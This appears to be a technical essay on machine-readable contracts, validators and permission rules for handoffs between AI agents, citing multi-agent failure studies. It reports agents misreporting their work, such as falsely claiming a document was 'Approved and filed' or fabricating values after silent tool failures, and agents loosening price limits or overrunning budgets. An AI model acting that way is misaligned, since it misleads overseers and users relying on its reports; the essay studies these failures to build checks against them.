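# Machine-readable contracts for handoffs between AI agents: preconditions, postconditions and escalation

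## Handoffs between AI agents and the idea of a software contract

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and choosing each next action based on the results so far. Developers often combine several agents in one system. An *orchestrator* splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called *sub-agents*. A *handoff* is the message and data that pass from one agent to another, in either direction, and a *delegation boundary* is the point where they pass. The agent that delegated a piece of work is its *parent*. This is usually the orchestrator, but a sub-agent that delegates further is also a parent.

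A *delegation contract* is a machine-readable statement of what must be true before and after a delegated task, and what happens if it isn't. A *validator*, a program outside the agents, checks those conditions at the delegation boundary. The idea of a contract comes from software engineering, where Bertrand Meyer developed it from the mid-1980s for pieces of code that call one another.

### What a sub-agent sees

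A language model's only information about a task is the text in its context, and each agent normally has its own context. Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to plan a trip to Lisbon for under 900 euros, with refundable bookings only, and the orchestrator sends a sub-agent the message "find a hotel in central Lisbon for 3 to 6 May". The sub-agent may return a very good non-refundable room for 700 euros, because nothing in its context marks that as a mistake. The return handoff also omits information. The orchestrator receives a name and a price, but not the pages the sub-agent read or the options it rejected, so it has little basis for telling a confirmed price from a guess.

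Developers separate agents' contexts on purpose. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) lists context isolation, parallel work and specialised models among the reasons for using several agents. But while a single agent keeps its whole history in one place, a group has to compress what it shares into messages, which loses information. Some systems reduce this loss with shared files or a shared conversation history, but often the receiving agent gets only the message.

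### How often handoffs go wrong

Cemri and colleagues collected traces (full records of runs) from seven open-source multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Experts built the taxonomy by reading about 150 traces. Three of the experts independently labelled a sample and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled the larger set of 1,642 traces. Of the failures recorded there, 44.2% fell under system design, 32.3% under misalignment between agents and 23.5% under verification. An earlier version of the paper, with about 200 traces, had the categories in the same order, at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%.

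These are shares of observed failures, not of tasks, and they do not directly show what a contract could prevent. System design covers agents that disobey the task specification, which a check on the result might catch, but also agents that repeat steps or do not recognise when to stop. Misalignment is more relevant to handoffs because it covers agents that withhold information, ignore another agent's input or fail to ask for clarification. In one trace, an agent handling a phone app did not tell its supervisor what form of username the login required, and the supervisor did not ask. Verification covers checks that were missing, incomplete or wrong. ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the roles of a software company, approved a chess program because the code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess.

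*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, matches the three categories to three places where a check can be made: the specification each agent receives, the handoff between agents, and the completion criteria for the joint output. This mapping is convenient, but the categories overlap in practice. The missing username, for example, could equally be classed as a failure of the handoff or of the original specification.

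*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of arranging several, across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. In one arrangement, "independent" agents worked in parallel without exchanging messages, and a final step joined their outputs. In another, a central orchestrator cross-checked the sub-agents' outputs before combining them. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under the central orchestrator.

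Kim and colleagues define the measure behind those two numbers as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures between agents, and they estimate it from the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in the traces. For failed tasks they use a separate ratio, the error rate of the group divided by that of a single agent, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The table shows both measures. Its last column is calculated from the average success rates and comes out slightly lower than their range.

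| Arrangement | Average success | Reasoning turns | Trace-level error factor | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised (agents debate) | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised (orchestrator) | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid (orchestrator and debate) | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

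The trace-level factor of 17.2 is also hard to interpret for the independent agents, because they exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them. In their statistical model, the factor had no significant effect of its own on success once they controlled for other features of coordination. The more dependable reading is that groups do worse than a single agent when nobody compares their outputs, and that a reviewing step recovers most of the loss but takes nearly four times as many turns. The reviewer was a language model, so the experiment does not test contracts.

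An orchestrator doesn't help with every task, either. On financial analysis, which splits naturally into parallel parts, the centralised arrangement outperformed the single agent by 80.8% in relative terms, but on planning tasks in a Minecraft environment it fell 50.3% short. There the orchestrator assigned one sub-agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, although only the crafting itself, done by a third agent, was necessary. Contracts on the first two handoffs would have added checks to work that didn't need doing.

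Both studies used models that are now old. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, examined more than 2,500 runs with newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. Each agent ran in its own container, with no shared files, and could reach the others only through messages. No agent in any trace fetched a source again on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim. Verification happened only where the protocol forced it, for instance through an automatic comparison of two results. The agents acted for different people or organisations, sometimes with opposed interests, which is a harsher setting than one orchestrator with its own sub-agents. But the finding also held in the several scenario families that were cooperative. This finding is probably the best single argument for putting the check outside the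 agents.

### Design by contract

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) starts with the example of a courier service in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of no more than 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not deal with parcels that are too heavy, too big or unpaid. Each side's obligation is a benefit to the other. Under Meyer's rule of "no hidden clauses", a client who meets the listed conditions is entitled to the result, and the courier may not add other conditions.

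In software the client is the code that makes a call and the supplier is the routine, or function, that it calls. Meyer's example is a small function, `put_child`, that adds a node to a tree (a data structure in which each node can have children). In plain words its contract reads:

```
put_child (new)
    require:  new refers to an existing node
    ensure:   new has this node as its parent
              this node has one more child than before
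```

The first condition is the *precondition*, which must hold before the function starts. The other two form the *postcondition*, which must hold when it finishes. In Eiffel, the programming language Meyer designed around the method, each condition is an expression that the computer evaluates as true or false. The last condition compares the number of children after the call with the number the program recorded on entry.

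An *invariant* is a condition that must hold for every object in a class. In a binary tree, for example, a node must be the parent of its own left and right children. The condition must be true once the program has created the object and after each call to a public function, though it may be temporarily false while the function runs. In an agent system, the nearest equivalent is a limit that every handoff must respect, such as the 900 euros for the trip to Lisbon.

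The contract also determines who is at fault. If a caller passes `put_child` an empty reference, the precondition fails and the bug is in the caller. The function is then not required to do anything, just as the courier is not required to deliver an 8-kilogram parcel. If the reference was good but the number of children did not go up, the postcondition fails and the bug is in the function. Because each condition has one responsible party, a programmer knows where to start the repair.

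Meyer therefore rejected defensive programming, which textbooks of the time recommended and in which every piece of code checks everything it receives, even if the caller has already checked it. He thought the redundant tests made programs more complicated and so less reliable. In his view, a condition should sit either in the precondition, where the caller guarantees it, or in the body of the function, which then handles the bad case, but never in both. Part of his reasoning applies well to agents. A supplier often lacks the context to deal with an abnormal case. For example, when a general-purpose module for stacks (last-in, first-out lists) encounters an empty stack, only the caller has the context to determine what that means for the larger program. A sub-agent with a missing input is in much the same position, which is one reason to send the failure back to its parent.

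He also had a rule for subcontracting. When a more specialised version of a function takes over a call, it may require less than the original contract and deliver more, but not the reverse, because the caller relies on the original. He noted a difficulty with parallel computation, too. A caller may confirm that a queue has room and then find it full because another process added an item in between. Agents that run in parallel and share a budget or a booking system face the same problem, since a precondition that held when the parent sent the task may no longer hold when the sub-agent begins.

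### What changes when the supplier is a language model

For Meyer, a broken assertion always reveals a bug and is never a special case that the program should expect. Run-time checking is mainly a tool for finding bugs during development. Programmers can choose how much of it to switch on, and may leave the postconditions of a trusted library unchecked. This approach relies on assumptions about the called code that were too ordinary to need defending, but at least three of them don't hold for language-model agents.

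One assumption behind software contracts is that the same input gives the same output. Given the same arguments and the same stored data, `put_child` does the same thing every time, so a test today is evidence of how it will behave tomorrow. Language models, however, usually pick their words partly at random. *MASLab* (2025), which presents a common codebase for multi-agent methods, lists unreliable and random generation among the basic limits of a single model. A sub-agent that met its postcondition on a hundred runs may miss it on the next, even if its code and instructions haven't changed. The system therefore has to keep checking every handoff that matters during normal operation, and its designers need to plan for failures.

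Another assumption is that programmers can write the conditions exactly. Trinity College Dublin's teaching notes *Design by Contract* quote Meyer calling precise definition of what each element should do "the first and perhaps most difficult problem" in making software more reliable. The conditions in his examples can still be written exactly, and even the requirement that a graph contain no cycles becomes a function that returns true or false. But no such function exists for "the summary is faithful to the report" or "the search was thorough".

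Code can test only part of a handoff, and a message in the correct format can still have the wrong content. *Maat* (Elina, 2026), a paper on a commercial validator by an author at the company that makes it, gives the example of a pricing agent that applies a 40% discount where the agreement allows 10%. The message is well formed, but ordinary code can still catch the error if someone has written the 10% limit into the contract. This is a *deterministic check*, which always gives the same verdict on the same input. It does not catch a false statement that violates no written rule. The alternative is a *model-graded check*, in which a language model judges whether the condition holds, but the validator may then give different verdicts on the same input.

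The last assumption is that the called code does not reinterpret its instructions. `put_child` executes the same statements whoever calls it and for whatever purpose, but a sub-agent receives its task as text and acts on the model's interpretation of it. Even when Cemri and colleagues explicitly told ChatDev not to use a fixed list of words in a version of the word game Wordle, the resulting program used one. Shekkizhar and colleagues found delegated sub-tasks that dropped or loosened limits such as price ceilings. They also found an agent that reported a document as "Approved and filed" when its lead could find no approval record in the agreed place. A sub-agent's claim that it has met the postcondition is therefore weak evidence that it has.

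This also weakens the rule of blame. With `put_child`, the contract makes clear whose bug it is. When a sub-agent misreads a vague instruction, both the parent's wording and the sub-agent's reading can contribute to the error, as they did with the missing username. The rule works only if someone has assigned the condition to one side beforehand. If the contract had listed the username format as a precondition, the supervisor would have been at fault for leaving it out. If the contract had required the phone agent to return the login requirements with any failed attempt, the phone agent would have been at fault.

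Gotshalks (2009), in lecture slides on Meyer's method, says that contracts are for communication between one piece of software and another, and that a precondition that a person will press a numeric key is wishful thinking, because the person may press anything. The program instead needs an input subsystem to turn unreliable messages from the outside world into reliable ones before the rest of the program relies on them. A sub-agent is software, but its output is more like the key press than the return value of `put_child`. The validator at a delegation boundary does the input subsystem's job, and has to do it in both directions because the parent's instructions are usually the output of a language model too.

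## What a delegation contract states

Elina's pricing agent gave a 40% discount where the customer's agreement allowed 10%. In an example with invented prices, an orchestrator asks the agent to quote an order with a list price of €10,000, and the agent returns a well-formed quote of €6,000.

A contract for the task could look like this in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data that people and programs can both read:

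```yaml
# Constructed example
contract: quote-order
parent: orchestrator
sub_agent: pricing-agent
inputs:
  list_price_eur: 10000
  max_discount: 0.10      # from the customer's agreement
preconditions:
  PRE-1: list_price_eur > 0
  PRE-2: max_discount >= 0 and max_discount < 1
postconditions:
  POST-1: result matches the schema quote-v1
  POST-2: result.price_eur >= list_price_eur * (1 - max_discount)
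limits:
  max_seconds: 60
  max_tokens: 20000
on_failure:
  return_to: orchestrator
  include: [failed_check, expected_value, actual_value]
```

Before the pricing agent starts, the validator checks the two preconditions against the values from the orchestrator, and both hold. When the quote comes back, POST-1 holds because the fields and their types are right. For POST-2, the validator computes the lowest permitted price as 10,000 × (1 − 0.10) = 9,000. The quoted price is 6,000, so the check fails. The quote doesn't reach any other agent, and the orchestrator receives the name of the failed check, the lowest permitted price and the quoted price. All four checks are deterministic.

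The permitted discount is an input because, if the validator took it from the pricing agent's reply, an agent that had misread the agreement as allowing 40% would pass. The orchestrator could misread the agreement too, and neither precondition above would catch that. The contract also covers only what its author thought of. A quote of €12,000 would pass both postconditions because neither sets an upper limit on the price.

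### Three published definitions

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, start from the problem of runaway cost. They describe two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and left their developers with a bill of $47,000. Their contract is a list of seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ):

- I, the input specification, contains a schema for the input, validation rules and any preprocessing. For a code-review agent, the input might be the name of a repository and the number of a proposed change, and the number must be above zero.
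- O, the output specification, contains a schema, a minimum quality score and formatting requirements. The code-review agent must return a summary, a list of issues and a decision, and must identify 80% of the issues correctly.
- S lists the skills the agent may use, including tools and areas of knowledge. An agent with a contract for data analysis may not make payments, even if it has technical access to a payment service.
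- R sets a budget for each resource, such as tokens, calls to outside services or money.
- T sets a starting time and a maximum duration.
- Φ contains the success criteria, each with a weight.
- Ψ lists the events that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded, such as exhausting any one of the budgets.

The contract counts as fulfilled when the weights of the satisfied criteria add up to at least a threshold θ, or Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ, where 1[φᵢ] is 1 if criterion i holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a designer gives a weight of 0.4 to a valid format, 0.3 to an answer within the time limit and 0.3 to a permitted discount, and sets θ at 0.7. The €6,000 quote then scores exactly 0.7 and fulfils the contract, even though it breaks the discount limit. A criterion is mandatory only if its weight is greater than the total of all weights minus θ, which here is 0.3, so the discount limit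 is not mandatory.

The quality score can't be verified in live use because nobody knows what all the issues are, so nobody can establish that a review found 80% of them. Ye and Tan's seven parts don't include the person or program that measures quality.

Ye and Tan also define the states a contract passes through. It begins as drafted and becomes active once resources are available and someone activates it. It then ends as fulfilled, violated (the agent exhausted a budget), expired (time ran out) or terminated (someone cancelled it). If a quote arrives after 20 seconds, well within budget, but fails its success criteria, none of these end states applies, and under the published transition rules the contract stays active. That makes sense if the agent will try again, but the contract has no field for where a failed result goes or who decides what to do with it. Ye and Tan leave contracts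 that require human approval to future work.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) come closer to supplying what is missing in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*. In their method for testing agents that act on someone's behalf, work can end as failed, cancelled, breached, disputed or unresolved. It counts as fulfilled only if evidence of the outcome has been accepted and the agent has discharged its obligations or validly transferred them. They also note that withdrawing an agent's authority does not erase commitments it has already made. For example, terminating the pricing agent's contract doesn't retract the €6,000 quote if the agent has already emailed it to the customer.

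*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a contract as four parts, C = (P, I, G, R). Preconditions (P) must hold before the agent starts. Invariants (I) apply to the agent's state at every step, and governance policies (G) apply to every action it takes, such as spending money or using a particular tool. Invariants and governance policies can each be hard or soft. One violation of a hard invariant breaches the contract, while a soft violation is tolerable if the agent complies again within a set number of steps. Recovery (R) lists the corrective actions for a soft violation.

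This definition has no field for postconditions. Bhardwaj instead derives an agent's postcondition from its invariants, which must all hold when it finishes. But some postconditions are false until the work is done, so they can't be invariants as written. Examples are Meyer's requirement that a node have "one more child than before" and the requirement that a quote exist. A contract writer can rephrase the second as "if the agent has finished, a quote exists", but this is an awkward way to state the purpose of the task. The discount limit fits more naturally, as a hard governance policy that forbids issuing a quote below €9,000.

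Recovery also covers only part of what a parent needs. If a soft violation has no automatic correction, the monitor reports this and escalates the violation to a human or the orchestrator. The definition assigns no recovery to hard violations, which are more serious.

Because language models are partly random, Bhardwaj requires only that the conditions hold with at least a chosen probability, and builds theorems and a benchmark from this requirement. That probability helps in choosing between pricing agents, but it isn't enough to decide whether to send a particular quote to the customer. Bhardwaj's contract language, ContractSpec, does support that decision. Its expressions can contain arithmetic and logic, as POST-2 does, but no loops or functions, so nobody can hide a program inside a contract. Bhardwaj has a patent pending and does not publish the implementation's detailed algorithms.

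*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) is mainly about companies that have to maintain agents while models, policies and data keep changing. It defines a contract with five parts, b = (C, I, A, V, G). The context (C) covers the caller's authority and the evidence the agent must have, and the input (I) is the request that starts the work. The acceptable outcomes (A) are a set of results, any of which satisfies the contract. The verdict (V) is a procedure that combines deterministic and model-graded checks and returns pass, fail or indeterminate. The operating envelope (G) limits time, tokens, tool use and cost, and includes absolute security prohibitions.

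Both kinds of check must pass, and they aren't weighted, so good formatting can't make up for a 40% discount. If a grader can't reach a conclusion on a safety rule, the check counts as a failure.

Song's most useful addition is probably the set of acceptable outcomes, which can include a refusal for lack of evidence and a referral to a human. Under the YAML contract above, a pricing agent that cannot find the price list has no acceptable reply, because only a quote passes. A better contract would also accept "unable to quote" with the name of the missing item, and would apply POST-2 only when there is a quote.

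Song also gives the contract an accountable owner and a status of draft, approved or deprecated, which a review sets rather than the author. These statuses describe the document, whereas Ye and Tan's states describe a single run. Each rule has a permanent identifier. Tests and software settings refer to the rules, but the contract names no tools, so engineers can replace the pricing agent's tools without changing it. Instructions for what follows a failure are in a separate handoff schema, which has a failure branch and a timeout, rather than in the contract's five parts. Song assumes that other software will enforce all this, and illustrates the method with a small test suite and a constructed case rather than a controlled experiment.

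| | Ye and Tan | Bhardwaj | Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Input schema and validation rules | Preconditions | Authority, required evidence, triggering request |
| During the work | Skills, resources, time | Invariants and governance policies | Operating envelope |
| On the result | Output schema, quality score, weighted criteria | No field of its own; follows from the invariants | Acceptable outcomes and a verdict |
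| After a failure | Nothing beyond ending the contract | Recovery, for soft violations only | A branch in a separate handoff schema |
| States | Six, for each run | None | Three, for the document |

A handoff contract must at least combine parts of these three definitions. It has to identify the parent and the sub-agent, list the preconditions, the postconditions and the limits on the work, and give a rule for combining the checks (in the YAML example, all of them must pass). It also needs a destination for every failure, which none of the three definitions lists as a part.

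### Prompts, schemas, tokens and protocols

The orchestrator could tell the pricing agent in a prompt never to discount by more than 10%, but whether that instruction has any effect depends on the model. Ye and Tan call this kind of instruction soft enforcement when it is used for token budgets, where the prompt includes the number of tokens the agent has left. In hard enforcement, an external monitor counts the tokens after each action and halts the agent at the limit. They cite earlier work in which models often exceeded a tight budget given in the prompt. Agents can also exceed the budget under hard enforcement, because the monitor can count a model call's tokens only when the call ends. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

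The 10% limit still belongs in the prompt. An agent that doesn't know about it will fail the check more often, and judging the agent by a condition it never received goes against the spirit of Meyer's rule on hidden clauses.

A JSON schema describes the form of data in JSON, the text format in which many of these systems exchange messages. It specifies which fields must be present and what type and range each value must have. An ordinary schema for quotes would accept €6,000, although the orchestrator could generate one for this order with a minimum price of 9,000. Standard JSON Schema cannot calculate that minimum from the list price and the discount, so another program has to. A schema also doesn't specify who receives a failure. In the YAML example, the schema is one of two postconditions.

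An access token is a credential that a service accepts as proof that the holder may do certain things. It limits what the pricing agent can access. If the token permits the agent to issue quotes, the agent can issue one for €6,000. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes letting an agent narrow a token's permissions before passing it on, for instance to read-only access to one folder. This would improve security, but it would still control access and not the quality of the answer.

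Agent protocols are easy to confuse with contracts because both govern handoffs. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes a protocol, which specifies how to call a service, from a contract, which must also specify what agents may do, under what preconditions, and how they may use resources.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an AI application calls tools on a server, and a developer can offer a sub-agent as such a tool. In the version of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), every tool has an input schema and may have an output schema. The server must validate all inputs. If there is an output schema, the server must return structured results that conform to it, and the client is advised, but not required, to validate them. A server can ask for missing information before it completes a call, which is similar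 to reporting a failed precondition. It can also report a breach of a business rule as an error, which the client should pass to the model so that the model can correct itself and retry.

A developer could therefore build the 10% limit into a pricing tool, and the orchestrator could supply the limit for each order as an ordinary argument. But MCP gives that argument no special status, and the check would run on the server, which produced the quote. Longer jobs, which resemble delegation more than a quick tool call does, come under an optional extension named Tasks (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

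In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), both sides are agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, describes the protocol as four objects. An agent card lists an agent's identity, abilities and address. A task is a unit of work, a message carries content between agents, and an artifact is a task's output. A task has two identifiers, a state, a history and its artifacts, but no field for conditions that an artifact must meet. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools. The orchestrator can't see how the pricing agent reached €6,000, which makes checking the result more important.

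Tomašev and colleagues criticise A2A because a parent would accept a task marked as completed without verifying it. They propose a field, `verification_policy`, in which the parent states before the work begins what evidence it will require, such as a signed test log from a named validator. A sub-agent that can't produce the evidence must decline the task. The foundation's description of a task doesn't include this field, but *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists an improved extension mechanism with declarations of requirements. Developers could probably use an extension to carry a contract if both agents support it. Version 1.0 also adds signature checks for agent cards, which help establish who the pricing agent is but not whether its quote is correct.

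### Contract-first decomposition

POST-2 takes one line because a discount limit is a number. For many tasks, nobody can write such a simple postcondition, so Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an orchestrator may delegate a sub-task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the orchestrator keeps splitting the sub-task until each part can be verified with an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated code test.

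The rule works well on a request like "prepare an offer for this customer", which is too vague to check as a whole but can be split into a quote, a delivery date and a covering letter. The quote can be checked against its postconditions, and code can compare the delivery date with the stock system. The letter is harder to check, for the same reason a persuasive essay is.

Suppose the orchestrator needs an essay in favour of a new bus line. It can split off the research and require every figure to match a source. Code can check the essay's length and whether each quotation appears word for word in its source. The orchestrator can also require answers to three named objections, though judging whether those answers are adequate takes a reader. An essay could meet all these conditions without being persuasive, because persuasiveness depends on order, emphasis and tone across the whole text. Splitting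 the task further won't produce a check for it. Splitting also adds handoffs, which can do more harm than good, as in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft tasks.

The orchestrator could define success exactly by requiring that, among 400 people, support for the bus line be at least five percentage points higher in a randomly chosen half who read the essay than in the half who didn't. But this trial would take days and cost far more than the essay, and the rule excludes checks that are too costly. The task therefore looks subjective partly because an exact test is too expensive. Having a person read the essay or a model grade it against a rubric would cost less, but neither check is as precise as the rule requires.

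Tomašev and colleagues write that a task like designing a compelling logo typically needs a human to specify what is wanted, with repeated feedback, and that work which is hard to verify needs either a highly trusted sub-agent or expensive oversight. They accept that people may disagree about a subjective result even with a precise rubric. In markets where agents hire one another, they suggest treating the work as successful unless the parent agent challenges it within a set period. A panel of human experts or AI agents would settle disputes that software can't resolve.

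These arrangements are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the rule as a binding constraint that makes every delegated objective verifiable. The paper is a proposal without experiments and gives no evidence of how often splitting produces verifiable parts. The rule is more convincing as a default. An orchestrator should try to divide the task into parts that code can check, and the contract should mark whatever remains for a person or a model to judge. Otherwise an essay that has passed only checks on length and quotations could appear to have passed as a whole.

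Even where a check is available, a contract may not be worth having. The orchestrator's own reasoning, negotiating and writing the contract, and verifying the result all add overhead. Because this overhead could exceed the value of the task, Tomašev and colleagues set a "complexity floor", below which short, low-stakes tasks with little uncertainty may skip the procedure. They don't give a figure for the floor, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on. Let p be the share of handoffs with a given error, L the loss from each error, d the share of errors that the check catches and c the overhead of the check per handoff. If we ignore correct handoffs that the check stops by mistake, the check is worth running when p × d × L > c.

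The €6,000 quote is €3,000 below the lowest permitted price. If one quote in 1,000 had this error and the check caught every case, it would save an average of €3 per quote, far more than the cost of comparing two numbers. A contract that took €300 of someone's time to write would pay for itself after about 100 quotes. A contract for a one-off request to reformat a list of dates would never recover that €300.

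## Preconditions: checks before a sub-agent accepts a task

A failed precondition usually costs less than a failed postcondition, because the sub-agent has not yet spent tokens, changed a record or sent anything. Suppose a user called Ana asks an orchestrator to get a redacted security summary to a vendor before a deadline, and the orchestrator delegates the sending to a sub-agent. Company policy requires a security review before anyone shares such a document externally, and nobody has approved this one. The first part of the contract could look like this:

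```yaml
# Constructed example
contract: send-vendor-summary
required_fields:
  document_id: DOC-118
  recipient: vendor-contact-7
  deadline: 2026-12-11
required_evidence:
  security_review:
    status: empty_match
    empty_match_means: not_approved
allowed_actions: [read_document, request_approval, send_external]
blockers:
  - active: true
    blocks: send_external
    prerequisite: security review approval for DOC-118
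    authority: security-review-team
    fallback: request_approval
```

The validator fills in the evidence status at run time, and the control layer (the software outside the models that grants permissions) fills in `allowed_actions`. The validator can then run the checks from top to bottom, because it needs the document's identifier to look up the review and the result of that lookup to know whether the blocker still applies. Authority doesn't depend on the evidence, so a designer could put that check earlier, for example if the lookups touch confidential records.

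### Required fields

The easiest check to run compares the required fields with a schema, but it covers only the rules that the contract's author wrote into the schema. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when web services that agents call as tools state rules in prose instead. Across 2,501 public interface descriptions, only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters had any machine-checkable constraint, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule only in prose.

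The researchers then sent 219 altered requests to live services from 27 vendors and set aside those that the services interpreted correctly. Where the schema contained the constraint, all 111 remaining requests produced an explicit error. Where only the prose contained it, 44 of the 61 remaining requests failed silently, meaning the service reported success but returned an empty or wrong result. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway they used to reach the vendors. The gateway's own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors, so the result mainly supports putting a validator in front of the recipient and is weak evidence about the vendors' own checks.

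A list of permitted values also helps the model that writes the request. When one field's description gave only one example of at least 17 accepted terms, twelve models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the accepted terms to the schema, the models chose an unaccepted term in none of 89 attempts. The gateway's error messages named the faulty parameter and its permitted values, which a parent agent can use to correct a handoff. The vendors' own messages read only "Invalid input", so the parent would have to guess what to change.

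A required field can contain a made-up value. When Li and colleagues showed models all twenty parameters of a service, two models filled in a parameter whose value they could not have known, and did so in every call (58 of 58 and 67 of 67). Five other models never did. If a contract requires only that an approval number be present, some orchestrators will probably supply one even when no approval exists.

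Song's handoff schema partly addresses this by using separate fields for verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known gaps in the evidence. The recipient must check a hypothesis independently before treating it as a fact. The schema also records an owner for every decision that changes something, and includes an identifier that prevents a retry from repeating an action. In Ana's case, "the review is probably finished" would go under hypotheses, and the validator would still have to look up the review.

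### Evidence

For each piece of required evidence, Song's method records one of four statuses:

- *Resolved* means that the lookup returned a value, such as an approval dated yesterday.
- *Empty match* means that the lookup worked but found no record.
- *Lookup error* means that the lookup failed, for instance because the database timed out.
- *Stale* means that the value is older than the contract allows.

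A failed lookup must not count as a "no". Song describes an agent that assumes a facility has zero capacity because its database timed out, and another that diagnoses "no outage" because it could not reach the monitoring data. The harm depends on what the contract asks the agent to check. If it asks for an approval and the review register times out, the sub-agent may conclude that Ana's document has none and bother the security team with a second request. If it asks for open security objections, the same mistake leads the sub-agent to conclude that there are none, and the document goes out. When a required item is unresolved, the agent may only withhold its conclusion or escalate, and it must name the missing item.

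An empty match is harder to interpret. Song has the contract specify, for each source, whether finding nothing counts as a verified negative, because that depends on what the source covers. If the register contains every security review, no record means no approval, as in the YAML above, but if some teams still approve documents by email, a missing record doesn't show that approval is missing.

Even a complete source can return nothing if it doesn't recognize a search term. Li and colleagues searched one service for people with the seniority `vp` at companies in a certain size range and got 28,417 results. With `vice_president` they got none, and in both cases the service reported success. When they wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range. In 41% of full agent runs that hit this kind of silent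 failure, the agent told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. In 11 of the 94 runs that ended on an empty result, the agent retried with another term, but none of those 11 runs recovered the data.

Li and colleagues recommend repeating a search that returns nothing, this time without the filter. This exposes a filter that the service ignores, but it doesn't settle the `vice_president` case, since the unfiltered search would return plenty of people whether or not the data included any vice presidents. A more reliable precondition would compare the search term with the source's accepted terms before the query runs.

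In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such failures themselves. They forced a model to call a tool that always returned an unusable result. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the result didn't support, or declined with an invented reason. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old, and the main analysis covered 688 items. When the tool reported an error or a timeout, the model was never dishonest under the main prompt. When the tool reported success, the model was dishonest in 8.1% of cases with empty results, 18.6% with stale results and 45.3% with values the tool had blacked out. *Lookup error* is therefore the easy case for a model, provided that someone reports the error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which outright denials mostly led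 to honest failure reports, while partial data led to fabrication in up to 38% of runs.

When Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a line with "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, overall dishonesty fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so these figures don't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. The line also depends on the model's own judgement. A validator that attaches Song's status to the data before any model reads it should be safer. Sethi and colleagues predict that turning silent failures into reported ones at this point would reduce dishonesty, but they leave the test to future work.

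Evidence, like the free space in Meyer's queue, can change between the check and the work. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a read that waits for computing capacity while someone revokes the permission for it. The paper proposes rechecking the source's version, its expiry date and the permission immediately before each read, in a single step that no update can interrupt. A failed check returns a specific reason, such as a changed source, stale data or a missing authorisation, so the parent agent can tell whether to fetch the data again or ask for access. A small reference program gave the specified verdict on all 1,024 combinations of synthetic faults tested, which confirms that it follows its specification, but the test did not use live data.

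### Authority

The next question is whether the sub-agent may do what the task requires. Under Song's rule, a sub-agent's allowed actions must lie within its parent's allowed actions *intersected* with the rights of the original caller, the person or system whose request started the work:

allowed(sub-agent) ⊆ allowed(parent) ∩ rights(caller)

Suppose the orchestrator serves the whole company and may read documents, request approvals, send documents externally and edit any customer record. Ana may do the first three and delete her own files. The sub-agent gets only the intersection, which is those three shared actions, so it may neither edit customer records nor delete files. If only the orchestrator's permissions counted, Ana could change a customer record by asking for it, although she may not do so herself. If only Ana's permissions counted, a sub-agent could delete her files even though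 nobody set up the orchestrator to delete anything.

The control layer has to compute this list at every handoff, because a parent agent that wrote the list itself might get a permission wrong or copy one from an email it had just read. The control layer also needs the original caller's identity, which systems can lose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which the orchestrator summarises the user's task and gives part of it to a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. The tool can verify the credential but cannot apply Ana's rights.

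Song adds that an agent created at runtime starts with no privileges of its own, and that an agent must not get around a refusal by using another tool or another agent.

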